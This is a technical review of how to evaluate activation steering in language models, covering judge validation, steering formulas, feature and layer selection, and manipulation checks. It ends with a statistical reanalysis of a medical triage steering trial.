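Experts' time is expensive, so samples tend to be small. In their study of answer formats in three open models, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a clinician co-author to check 16 of the models' unsteered free-text answers. The clinician saw the patient's message and the model's answer, but not the reference answer, the model's name or the labels from the two automated judges. The clinician then assigned each answer to one of the four urgency levels, or marked it "deferred" if it left the decision open until the patient supplied more information.

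The clinician and the automated judges agreed on 14 of the 16 answers, with a kappa of 0.81. Kappa is high partly because the five possible labels reduce chance agreement to about 35%. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is wide, from 62% to 98%.

The clinician also fully agreed with eight of the recommendations, partially agreed with the other eight, and fully disagreed with none. An answer could still be harmful without drawing full disagreement. In one case that the reference standard classed as an emergency, the automated judges classified the model's answer as recommending a doctor within 24–48 hours. The clinician thought the model had put off the decision, and noted that the patient needed an urgent recommendation.

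Even a true zero would prove little. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate $p$, the probability of finding none in 16 randomly chosen answers is $(1-p)^{16}$. This falls to 5% only when $p$ is about 17%:

$$(1 - 0.17)^{16} \approx 0.05$$

If 16 answers show no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one patient in six, at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, finding no harm in $n$ answers rules out rates above roughly $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above 3% therefore takes about 100 harmless answers, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300.

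This calculation assumes a random sample. Fraile Navarro and colleagues deliberately took four answers from each of four groups, including some that the automated judges had marked wrong and some that deferred the decision. That was a reasonable way to check whether the judges' labels made clinical sense, but the sample can't be used to estimate how often the models give bad advice.

### Checking automated judges

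When a trial produces thousands of outputs, an expert can't read them all, so researchers often have a language model rate the answers and ask an expert to check a sample. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to find hallucinations in a model's reasoning, meaning claims that contradicted medical facts or the question itself. The physician on the team checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 96. The physician also independently rated the severity of each claim, and these ratings correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.86.

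The 96% is the judge's precision, the share of the claims it flagged that really were hallucinations. A judge could miss half of all hallucinations and still have a precision of 96%. Liu and colleagues considered it infeasible to estimate how many the judge had missed and treat their counts as lower bounds. The correlation doesn't reveal a constant bias either, since it would stay at 0.86 if the judge rated every claim one point too severe.

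For a steering trial, it matters most whether the judge is equally accurate on steered and unsteered answers. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful in both conditions, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful unsteered answers but only 70% of the harmful steered ones. The measured harm rates will be 9% and 7%, and steering will seem to have prevented more than a fifth of the harm. This bias is a risk in this study because steering made the model's reasoning much longer, and a judge may overlook more in a long text. Liu and colleagues balanced their sample of 100 by dataset and severity, but not by steering condition.

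An automated judge can also measure the wrong thing. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered models towards concepts such as "evil" and used Google's Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each output expressed the concept. They deliberately instructed it to accept any word linked to the concept. For one small model, the measured presence of "evil" rose at low steering strengths, dipped, and then rose again. The researchers read the outputs and found that the first rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil.

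They then gave the judge stricter instructions, with examples of sadness and gloomy poetry that should not count, and most of the false rise disappeared. Someone who saw only the first scores might have chosen a steering strength at which the model was merely gloomy.

Comparing the judge's labels with a person's doesn't necessarily catch this kind of error. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), an automated judge labeled steered outputs as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. Its labels matched a human annotator's 94% of the time, but the annotator followed the judge's own definitions, which accepted an answer that merely "relates to" the concept. The agreement is good evidence that the judge applied the definitions as a person would, but it doesn't show whether the definitions suit the purpose, which in medicine or finance is a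 question for an expert.

High average agreement can also hide failures. Diallo and colleagues compared people's ratings of text quality with scores from the language model that had written the texts. The correlation averaged 0.776 but ranged from 0.157 to 0.985, so in some conditions the automated score was almost useless as a substitute for human ratings.

A useful check of a judge samples answers from both the steered and unsteered conditions, including some the judge passed and some it flagged. A domain expert rates them without seeing the judge's labels. The experimenter can then estimate the judge's false alarms and misses in each condition, and find out whether the judge's errors alone could explain a difference between the conditions.

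### Using a steering tool

Labarta and colleagues watched eight people use steering to find out why CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches text labels, had made a mistake. All eight were machine-learning researchers or engineers, so they were experts on models and not on any professional task, and seven had never steered a model before. In one task, words written on a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one.

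The participants first looked at the features that had contributed most to each prediction. Then they got a slider for each feature, which changed its value from $a$ to

$$a' = a(1 + m)$$

with $m$ between −1 and 1. Moving the slider to −1 ablated the feature, and moving it to 1 doubled it. All eight participants corrected both kinds of mistake, after an average of 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. Seven of them relied mainly on suppressing suspicious features. Six said that their trust now rested on seeing the prediction respond to the slider, where earlier some had trusted an explanation because it sounded plausible.

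The perfect success rate is weak evidence that the tool would be useful in practice. The tool displayed the correct label next to each image, so participants could keep moving sliders until the model gave the right answer. A doctor with a new patient would not have that label. One person fixed the first task on the fourth attempt without recognising what was wrong. Another amplified features for bananas and cities until the model answered "Banana" and "Berlin". The faults were also easy to see in the images. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which probably explains some of the improvement on the second task.

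The interviews reveal more about how people understand such a tool. Only one of the eight participants correctly understood what the slider did. The others thought, for example, that they were changing the model's weights or retraining it. Still, three worried that changing one feature would disturb others, and three pointed out that fixing one image did not show that the fix would work on the next. One participant would want robustness tests before any medical use, which otherwise "would be too uncertain for me".

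To find out whether steering helps professionals, researchers would have to give them cases from their own field and hide the correct answers. They could also connect some of the sliders that adjust the model's internal features to unrelated features without telling the participants. If participants trusted those sliders as much as the real ones, their confidence would not be evidence that the tool worked.

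## Choosing the feature, setting the strength and checking that the edit took effect

Before experts judge a steered answer, the experimenter has to decide what to edit, where in the model to edit it, and by how much. A poor choice or an unnoticed bug can make a good method look useless.

### Formulas for the four edits

Let $h$ be the activation for one token at one layer, $h'$ the edited activation, and $u$ a direction scaled to length 1. The component of $h$ along $u$ is the dot product $h \cdot u$, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and summing the results. Adding the direction with steering strength $\alpha$ gives

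$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

Many papers add a difference of group averages without scaling it to length 1. The size of the edit is then $\alpha$ times the length of that difference, so the same $\alpha$ in two papers can mean edits of very different sizes.

Ablation subtracts whatever component the activation has:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The affine edit moves the component to a neutral value $b$:

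$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_+ \cdot u + \mu_- \cdot u}{2}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of two groups of texts, such as applications from men and from women. If these averages lie at 3 and −1 along the direction, the neutral value is 1. The edit moves each activation to this value, so an activation at 2.5 moves by −1.5 and one at −0.5 moves by +1.5. The table compares this edit with the other two.

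| Component before the edit | After adding with $\alpha = -1.5$ | After ablation | After the affine edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the direction shifts both activations equally, so their difference along it remains available to later layers. Ablation and the affine edit both remove this difference, but ablation can push activations far outside their usual range. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that ablating race and gender directions left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. They instead applied the affine edit to every token at every layer, which kept the models working and greatly reduced bias in hiring decisions. They also divided each number in the difference of averages by its standard deviation, so that a few highly variable ones would not dominate the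 direction.

Clamping needs the SAE's formula for its feature values:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + a)$$

$W$ and $a$ are numbers fixed by the SAE's training, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The experimenter sets feature $i$ to a chosen value $c$, leaves the other values alone and rebuilds the activation:

$$h' = b_{\text{SAE}} + c\,d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j d_j$$

As before, each $d$ is a feature's direction, and $b_{\text{SAE}}$ is the SAE's constant offset. The rebuilt activation differs from the original even if $c$ equals the feature's old value, because an SAE's reconstruction is only approximate. The experimenter can avoid this extra change by adding only the intended difference to the original activation:

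$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

Tiwari and colleagues used this formula with $c = 0$ to ablate truth features. Anyone who uses the rebuilt activation instead should compare the steered run with one that passes through the SAE without changing any feature.

Researchers choose $c$ in different ways. Basu and colleagues used a feature's average value on the hazards the model had caught, or twice that value. Arad and colleagues increased the feature by a multiple of the highest value of any feature, so the size of the edit varied with the text.

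### Four ways to choose a feature

The simplest score for an SAE feature is a difference of means, its average activation on texts with the concept minus its average activation on texts without it. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared this score with three other statistics, including one based on how often a feature is active. With all four, adding more top-ranked features stopped helping beyond a certain number and sometimes hurt. They then kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100. One likely reason is that SAEs often split a concept into several similar features, some of which rank low but steer well.

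A sparse probe is trained on all the features together. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, trained one to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient was Black or white. They gave the probe each feature's highest value in the note and penalised the probe's weights, which drove most of them to zero. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, so the probe could not rely on explicit mentions. The top feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and, on its own, predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in a small Gemma 2 model and 0.72 in a larger one. A sparse probe produces a short list of features, but when two features carry the same information it may keep only one.

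Significance tests tend to select many features. Basu and colleagues tested 16,384 features and identified 3,695 as hazard features, after a correction that should keep false discoveries to about 5% of those selected. But a significant difference can have an irrelevant cause. Most of the hazard cases came from physicians' vignettes and most of the harmless cases from real patients' messages, so a feature that responded only to the way physicians write could have passed the test. Testing on only the vignettes would have removed this problem.

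The fourth method measures a feature's effect on the output. Arad and colleagues amplified one feature at a time while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the feature's associated words became. This requires only one short run per feature and no texts about the concept. Keeping only the features that scored highest on this measure raised the average number of associated words in a steered text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

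On the AxBench benchmark, this filter raised the steering score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at a later one. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered results with AxBench's published scores of 0.19 and 0.14. Their own unfiltered rerun scored higher than those published scores, so the filter accounts for only part of the reported gain.

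A score based on words can favour features that change only the vocabulary. For a decision, it makes more sense to measure the effect on the gap between the options. Tiwari and colleagues took $M$, the model's score for "true" minus its score for "false", and calculated how fast it changed with each feature:

$$A_i = \text{average over cases of } \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

A triage version would use the scores for "urgent" and "routine". The result predicts only the effect of a small change, and the absolute value doesn't show whether the feature pushes different cases in opposite directions, so the top candidates still need testing with real edits.

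### Why a predictive feature may not control the output

Tiwari and colleagues compared the 100 features most closely aligned with a truth probe with the 100 that had the largest values of $A$. Only 12 features appeared on both lists. This overlap is far larger than the 0.6 expected by chance, but still small enough to show that the probe's direction was a poor guide to what the model was sensitive to.

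One reason is that features have different roles. Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of Gemma 2's layers mostly tracked words in the input, while those in the last third mostly made certain words more likely in the output. A feature that marks the word "rash" in a patient's message may help later layers represent what the patient means without making any particular answer more likely.

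A probe can also align closely with a feature that is hardly ever active, so ablating that feature has little effect. When Tiwari and colleagues took the features' actual values into account, ablating the 16 they selected flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for 16 features chosen by alignment alone.

Redundancy is a third reason. If several features carry the same information, the model can still use the others when one is removed. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that models adopt, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. Activating a feature avoids this problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applied both tests to 405 features. Ablation supported a causal role for 183 of them. Activating features where they had been inactive supported a causal role for 262, including 100 that had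 failed the ablation test. However, activation shows only that a feature can cause a behaviour, not that the model normally relies on it.

Even capable AI systems choose features that predict a behavior without controlling it. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents had to find a feature for Portuguese. Some found one that made the model answer fluently in Portuguese, but the features four others chose had no effect on the answers to any of the six test prompts.

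### Checking labels on text from the field

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, describes one Gemma 2 feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". When Ahsan and Wallace ran the model on discharge summaries, this feature was often active on surgical replacements, such as new heart valves. Another feature, which the catalogue described as being about highway development, was active on words like "bypass" and concerned blood flow and dialysis. The descriptions fit the general text on which they were based, but someone searching the catalogue for a surgery feature would have missed the first one.

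Ahsan and Wallace wrote new labels using Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model. They gave the model the ten clinical passages that activated a feature most strongly and ten that did not activate it, and asked it to describe the feature. They then scored how well each description distinguished passages that activated the feature from those that did not. They included passages that activated the feature weakly or moderately, which matters because a description can fit the ten strongest examples and fail on the rest.

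Reading the clinical passages also shows what else an edit might affect. The feature for Black patients was active on "African American" and on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Ablating it would therefore change how the model processes a note about a cocaine overdose, as well as hiding the patient's race.

### Which layer and which tokens

Probes are little help in choosing a layer. Basu and colleagues' hazard probes had AUCs between 0.95 and 0.98 at all 28 layers of Qwen, so they could not be used to rule any layer out. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. Probe performance was at ceiling at every layer, but edits had their largest effect at layer 5. It is also risky to copy the best layer from another study. In *Steering the Language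 Axis*, the best layers for changing a model's output language varied with the model, the pair of languages and the direction of the change.

An edit at an early layer leaves more computation that can use the change, but also more that can cancel it. An edit at a late layer is more likely to directly affect which words the model chooses. The experimenter therefore has to try edits at several layers.

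The choice of tokens matters when making a direction as well as when applying it. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) took a model that reads images and text and trained probes on it to tell which of four classes of emotion a photograph showed. The layer 0 probe scored 25%, which is chance, at the last token of the prompt. It scored 66% at the first token of the answer, because that token already contained the model's answer. A direction made from that token would partly represent the word "fear".

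It is also safest to compute the steering direction from the same tokens that the edit will change. Basu and colleagues averaged activations over the whole message for their probes, but added their steering direction only at the last token, where activations may look different. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that medical features can be completely inactive at the last token of multiple-choice prompts.

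### From no effect to broken text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues developed a theory of what happens as steering strength increases. They proved their main results for a simplified model in which every word belongs to exactly one concept, then found broadly similar patterns in eleven language models.

When the steering strength $\alpha$ is small, the damage to the model's general ability to predict text grows with $\alpha^2$, so halving $\alpha$ cuts the damage to a quarter. As $\alpha$ increases, the probability that the target concept appears in the output changes little at first, then rises steeply, then levels off. Most words become more likely up to some strength and less likely beyond it. Words unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths, so there can be a useful range in which the concept is strong and the text is still varied.

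At very high strength, the output stops depending on the prompt. The model rescales each activation to a standard size before using it, so once the added vector $\alpha u$ is much larger than the original activation $h$, the rescaled result is almost the same whatever $h$ was. Steering towards "medical" at a strength of 200 made "cardiovascular" and "clinical" among the most likely next words. A triage model in this state would respond to the lithium message and the request for hand cream in the same way.

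Decisions change more abruptly than probabilities, because a decision changes only when one option overtakes another. Suppose "urgent" trails "routine" by 2 points in one case and by 6 in another, and each unit of strength closes the gap by 1 point. At a strength of 1 the edit appears to do nothing, at 3 it flips the first case, and at 7 it flips both. If only the first patient is in danger, a strength of 3 gives the right decision in both cases, but 7 wrongly marks the second as urgent. A trial that tests only one strength could easily miss these differences.

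Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The experimenter first finds the highest strength at which the text has not clearly broken down, then searches below it for the strength that makes the concept most present while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. For a decision task, the second step should maximize correct decisions instead of the concept's presence. Since the best strength varies with the prompt, a single value will still be too weak for some cases and too strong for others.

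Strengths are easier to interpret as a share of the activation's usual size:

$$\alpha_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\alpha}{\text{median length of } h \text{ at that layer}}$$

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) first tested strengths from 5 to 40, the highest of which was only 8.6% of the usual activation size. These edits had no consistent effect, and the paper then tested larger ones.

Scaling the steering strength to a model's activations can remove a false null result without giving control over the model's behavior. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes seven runs, two of which showed exactly zero effect at a fixed strength. Both showed an effect when the researchers scaled the strength to each model's activations. But in Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction raised the share of incorrect answers from 53% to 80%,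 and subtracting the same amount raised it to 78%. Adding and subtracting a direction that controlled honesty should have had opposite effects, so this looks more like damage to the model. The researchers drew no causal conclusion.

### Separate cases for choosing and testing

Trying 28 layers at five strengths gives 140 settings. If none of them works and each has a 5% chance of appearing to, about seven will look successful. So the experimenter should choose the feature, layer, tokens and strength on one set of cases, then test them on another set without changing them. Two notes about the same patient should go in the same set, as should a vignette and its rewritten version.

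Zhou followed this rule strictly, dividing 1,404 photographs into one set for finding directions, one for choosing settings and one for a final check. Zhou then applied the fixed "fear" direction to a different task, judging from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. To keep the direction from raising alarms just because it partly detected rubble, Zhou had removed pictures of disasters and damaged buildings from the emotion photographs, including 45% of the fear pictures. The edit raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27% to 76%, but it did this by making the model more likely to flag any building. The model became no better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

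The triage trial was less strict about separating training data from test data. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on all 400 test cases and made a steering direction from the same 144 hazards they then tested it on. The trial's results may therefore look better than they would on new patients.

Choosing the steering strength on one set of data and testing it on another does not stop the choice from influencing the result. Ahsan and Wallace chose their strength on 100 hospital notes and tested it on 500 others. They picked the strength that produced the most "yes" answers to a question about the patient's risk, relative to a measure of how unnatural the text became. The test can show that the feature can raise the predicted risk, but the size of the increase partly reflects how they chose the strength. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes a similar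 point about its own experiment, which used a task, layer and strength selected for their strong effect. The researchers could therefore study how successful steering works, but not how often steering succeeds.

### Checking that the edit took effect

Several manipulation checks are cheap enough for every trial:

- Run the edit at a strength of zero. The output should match the unsteered output exactly.
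- Measure the activation after the edit. It should have the intended component at the edited layer, and measurements at later layers show whether the model cancels the change.
- Reverse the edit. If the model uses the direction as supposed, decisions should tend to move the other way.
- Check that the answers are still usable. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a flip only if the model still answered "true" or "false", which it always did. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, asked a model for exactly two whole numbers, and at one strength 106 of 216 answers to one group of prompts broke this rule.
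- Ask the model about the concept. Ahsan and Wallace told the model to state the patient's race before answering, and after steering it named the intended race in 78% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and the race.

A positive control is a case where the edit must visibly work if the method works at all. One option is to add a direction with an obvious effect, such as changing the output language, using the same code, layer and tokens. If the model keeps writing in English, something is wrong with the setup. This control doesn't test the chosen feature, so it helps to add a second one that applies the real edit to an easier question. For example, an edit meant to change triage decisions should at least change the model's answer to "Does this message describe an emergency?"

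Walsh and Barkett ran a control of this second kind. They had found a direction in Gemma 3 4B for whether a financial gain or loss was settled or only on paper. Steering along it did not reliably change how much the model bet. They then asked the model to classify each situation as settled or on paper. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. Since the edit barely changed these answers, the betting result is weak evidence that the model ignores the concept when betting. The control was also imperfect, because it used a slightly different version of the direction and some prompts repeated the instructions.

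*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a way to measure how often a test misses a real effect. For each feature, the researchers ablated a direction calculated to strongly influence the concept's word. In one small model, their test detected the effect for 79% of 94 features. The test missed about one effect in five, even with directions chosen to produce one, so a null result from it would be informative but not conclusive.

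Without such controls, a null result is hard to interpret. The code may never have applied the edit, the strength may have been too low, or later layers may have cancelled the change. The measured behaviour may also have already been at its limit. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the model gave no truthful answers in one condition even before steering, so no edit could have made it less truthful. In the triage trial, clamping hazard features changed no decisions, and neither did clamping random ones. Basu and colleagues reported no positive control for this edit, so it is unclear whether these features have no effect on the model's decisions or the edit failed to take effect.

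## Measuring the change in decisions: a trial in medical triage

In March 2026, Basu and colleagues published a triage trial that compared four ways to steer a model on the same 400 cases. They concluded that no current steering method reliably turns the information in a model's activations into better answers. The paper gives the raw counts needed to redo most of the calculations, and several of its conclusions look different after recalculation.

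### What counted as a detected hazard

One physician on the team wrote all 200 vignettes, which cover a mix of hazards. Only two concern cardiac emergencies and six concern anaphylaxis, while 21 concern privacy and 16 concern prescription adherence.

The prompt presented a patient's message as one shared by a care coordinator. The model had to determine whether the message contained a hazard and, if so, what to do. The prompt gave "call 911, contact doctor, routine follow-up" as examples. The scoring software counted an answer as a detection if it contained at least one of 23 phrases, such as "call 911", "call your doctor" and "same day".

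The 23 phrases do not include "contact doctor", so a model that copied this example from the prompt would score a miss. "Contact the patient's healthcare provider", a natural thing to write to a coordinator, would also count as a miss. "No need for an ambulance" would count as a detection. A good answer about a privacy breach might not need any of the phrases.

Basu and colleagues also rescored the unsteered answers with a refined rule. Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105 of the 144 hazards (45.1% to 72.9%), so the refined rule counts as detected at least 40 of the 79 hazards that the original rule scored as missed. The steering results use the original rule. The researchers argue that its faults affect steered and unsteered answers equally, but that holds only if steering does not change the model's phrasing.

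### The edits and their controls

On Steerling-8B, the concept bottleneck model, the researchers overwrote 20 concepts per case. They picked the concepts whose values differed most between the hazards the model had caught and those it had missed, leaving the case under test out of the calculation. They set these concepts to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, or to values typical of caught hazards. As a control, they overwrote randomly chosen concepts, at 0 and 1 only.

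On Qwen, they clamped the 20 SAE features most associated with hazards at layer 14, and clamped random features as a control. The other two methods added a direction to the last token's activation:

$$u = \frac{\bar h_{\text{caught}} - \bar h_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{caught}} - \bar h_{\text{missed}} \rVert}$$

The steering direction is the average activation on the 65 caught hazards minus the average on the 79 missed ones, scaled to length 1. The paper calls this edit "activation patching" at layer 22 and a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23, although it has nothing to do with truth. Because both versions use the same formula at adjacent layers, the trial effectively compares three methods, and the two versions are a rough check on each other. Only the layer-23 version had a random direction as its control.

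The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns an activation into a score for every token, and applies it to earlier layers. The researchers used it to track how highly words like "ambulance" and "911" ranked, and found that the ranks for caught and missed hazards differed most at layer 22. Even at the final layer, the average rank on caught hazards was 13,380 out of 152,064. Basu and colleagues infer that the model handles hazards through distributed representations, but low ranks would be expected either way, because the measurement concerns the first token of the reply and few replies begin with "ambulance".

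### Corrections and disruptions

In this trial, a correction turns a missed hazard into a detection, and a disruption does the reverse. The Steerling rows below cover only the 132 hazards in the vignettes, and the Qwen rows cover all 144.

| Edit | Corrected | Disrupted | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts at 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −6.1 points |
| Steerling, hazard concepts at a high but normal value | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −3.8 points |
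| Steerling, random concepts at 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −2.3 points |
| Qwen, hazard features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +7.6 points |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +10.4 points |
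| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −4.2 points |

The last column is corrections minus disruptions, divided by the number of hazards. The best result in the trial was Qwen's at strength 10, where detections rose from 65 to 80, increasing sensitivity from 45.1% to 55.6%.

For the first Steerling row, the paper reports a net effect of −33.2 points, the 20.0% correction rate minus the 53.2% disruption rate. These rates have different denominators, 85 and 47, so their difference does not describe any group of patients. Sensitivity fell by 6.1 points, from 47 detections in 132 to 39. The paper calls this row the best hazard-concept setting, which is odd because it switches the hazard concepts off. If the concepts worked as labelled, switching them off should have made the model miss more hazards and correct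 none.

A rate based on 79 cases is uncertain. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with $k$ successes in $n$ cases:

$$\frac{k + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence}$$

For 19 of 79, this gives $(20.9 \pm 7.7)/82.8$, or 16.0% to 34.5%. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small counts. For 0 of 79, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 4.6%.

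McNemar's test asks whether an edit made a net difference. It ignores cases with the same decision in both runs and looks only at the flips. If the edit had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The edit at strength 10 produced 23 flips, and the chance that 23 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 19 to 4 is 0.26%. With $b$ corrections and $c$ disruptions, a common approximation is

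$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

Here it gives 8.5, so $p \approx 0.004$. The researchers tried five strengths, which made a good result by chance more likely, but multiplying the exact $p$-value by five still gives only 0.013. For Steerling's 17 corrections and 25 disruptions, $p$ is 0.28, so the drop in sensitivity could easily be due to chance.

The same test can compare an edit with its control, where $b$ counts the hazards detected only under the edit and $c$ those detected only under the control. Basu and colleagues report $p = 0.84$ for hazard concepts against random concepts, but the counts in the table can't produce that value. The model detected 39 hazards with the hazard concepts set to 0 and 44 with the random ones set to 0, so $p$ must lie between 0.27 and 0.66, however much the two groups overlap. The published figure may come from another setting. The conclusion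 still holds, since nothing suggests that the hazard concepts did better than random ones.

### Flips that happen without steering

In the random control on Steerling, setting a few random concepts to zero flipped 55 of 132 decisions, even though the value of a typical concept in that model is already close to zero, at about 0.0001. Basu and colleagues attribute the flips to a general disturbance of the model's text generation.

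Ordinary sampling is a simpler explanation. The researchers ran the baseline at a temperature of 1, so the software drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Steerling flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of harmless cases, so it barely distinguished between them. On a second run, a model that flags a random third of all cases would "correct" about a third of its misses and "disrupt" about two thirds of its detections. The paper's method would score this as a net −33 points, even though sensitivity had not changed. The random control came close to these rates, correcting 31% and disrupting 62%.

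Such a weak baseline is not surprising, because the release note, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether concept steering can correct a model that is competent at the task.

A trial can avoid this confusion by running the unsteered model twice. The share of decisions that differ between the two runs is the floor for flips. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues measured this floor for clinical decisions in *Instability Floors* (2026). They gave a model 16 invented cases ten times each, changed nothing between runs, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case. On average, two runs differed on 8.7% of decisions. The figure ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for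 which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to size or developer, so a floor measured on one model can't be used for another.

Subtracting the floor from the flip rate is not enough. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the unsteered model flags a particular case, and $p_1$ the probability after steering. If the two runs are independent, the chance of a flip is

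$$p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = \frac{f_0 + f_1}{2} + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

where $f_0 = 2p_0(1-p_0)$ and $f_1 = 2p_1(1-p_1)$ are the floors for the two conditions. Suppose steering raises the chance of flagging a hazard from 30% to 50%. The average floor is 46% and the flip rate is 50%, so a large improvement adds only 4 points. But 35% of runs go from missed to detected and 15% go the other way, and the difference between these is the full 20 points. That is why a trial should count flips in each direction and use McNemar's test. It also means that a flip rate close to the floor is no proof that an edit did nothing.

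Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes most of the noise. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, three of four models run on a local machine always repeated their answers under greedy decoding, but a model rented over the internet gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes on maths problems changed between greedy runs with identical settings. The remaining differences come from rounding, which depends on the hardware and on how it groups the calculations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found moderate variation in the 16-bit format that the triage trial used for Qwen, and almost none in a 32-bit format.

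In the triage trial, Basu and colleagues sampled Qwen's baseline answers at a temperature of 1 but used greedy decoding for the steered runs at layers 22 and 23. They describe no unsteered greedy run, and the counts of 79 missed and 65 detected hazards match the sampled baseline, so some flips are probably due to the change in decoding. The runs at strength 1 give a rough idea of how many. Two weak edits and a random one produced splits of 5 and 5, 6 and 6, and 7 and 7, which is how noise would look. The split of 19 and 4 at strength 10 is far more uneven, so the change in decoding is unlikely to explain it.

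### What the best result may consist of

The edit at strength 10 very probably made Qwen's answers match the list of phrases more often, but it is much less certain that the edit improved triage.

The phrase list determined which hazards counted as caught, so it also shaped the direction. According to the refined rule, Qwen had flagged at least 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards in other words. All 19 corrections could have come from those 40. In that case, steering would have changed wording such as "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" without helping any patients. Rescoring the steered answers with the refined rule would test this with almost no extra work.

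The paper also doesn't report the number of false alarms for any steered run, only for the baseline, where Qwen wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. An edit that made the model more likely to flag any case, hazardous or harmless, would also have corrected missed hazards and disrupted few detections. If the edit at strength 10 added 27 or more false alarms, specificity fell by at least as much as sensitivity rose. The researchers ran all 400 cases on Steerling in every main condition, so they should have the false-alarm counts for at least that model.

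The overlap between the hazards used to build the direction and those used to test it is probably a smaller problem than it would be for a classifier, because the edit adds the same list of numbers in every case and no single case contributes much to that list. Still, a test on new cases would be easy, and the researchers avoided such overlap elsewhere by leaving out the case under test when they chose Steerling's concepts and by cross-validating the probes.

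At strength 5, steering along the layer-23 direction increased detections by a net 10, while steering along a random direction reduced them by 6, a difference of 16 in 144 cases. This comparison supports the edit, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test the random direction at strength 10.

### An exact zero

Clamping SAE features changed no decisions, even at twice the normal value. Basu and colleagues argue that later layers compensated for the edit, because the residual stream lets information bypass a single layer. But their method rebuilds the residual stream itself at layer 14, so later layers read only the rebuilt version. Those layers could still counteract the change, but they would have to do so completely in every case.

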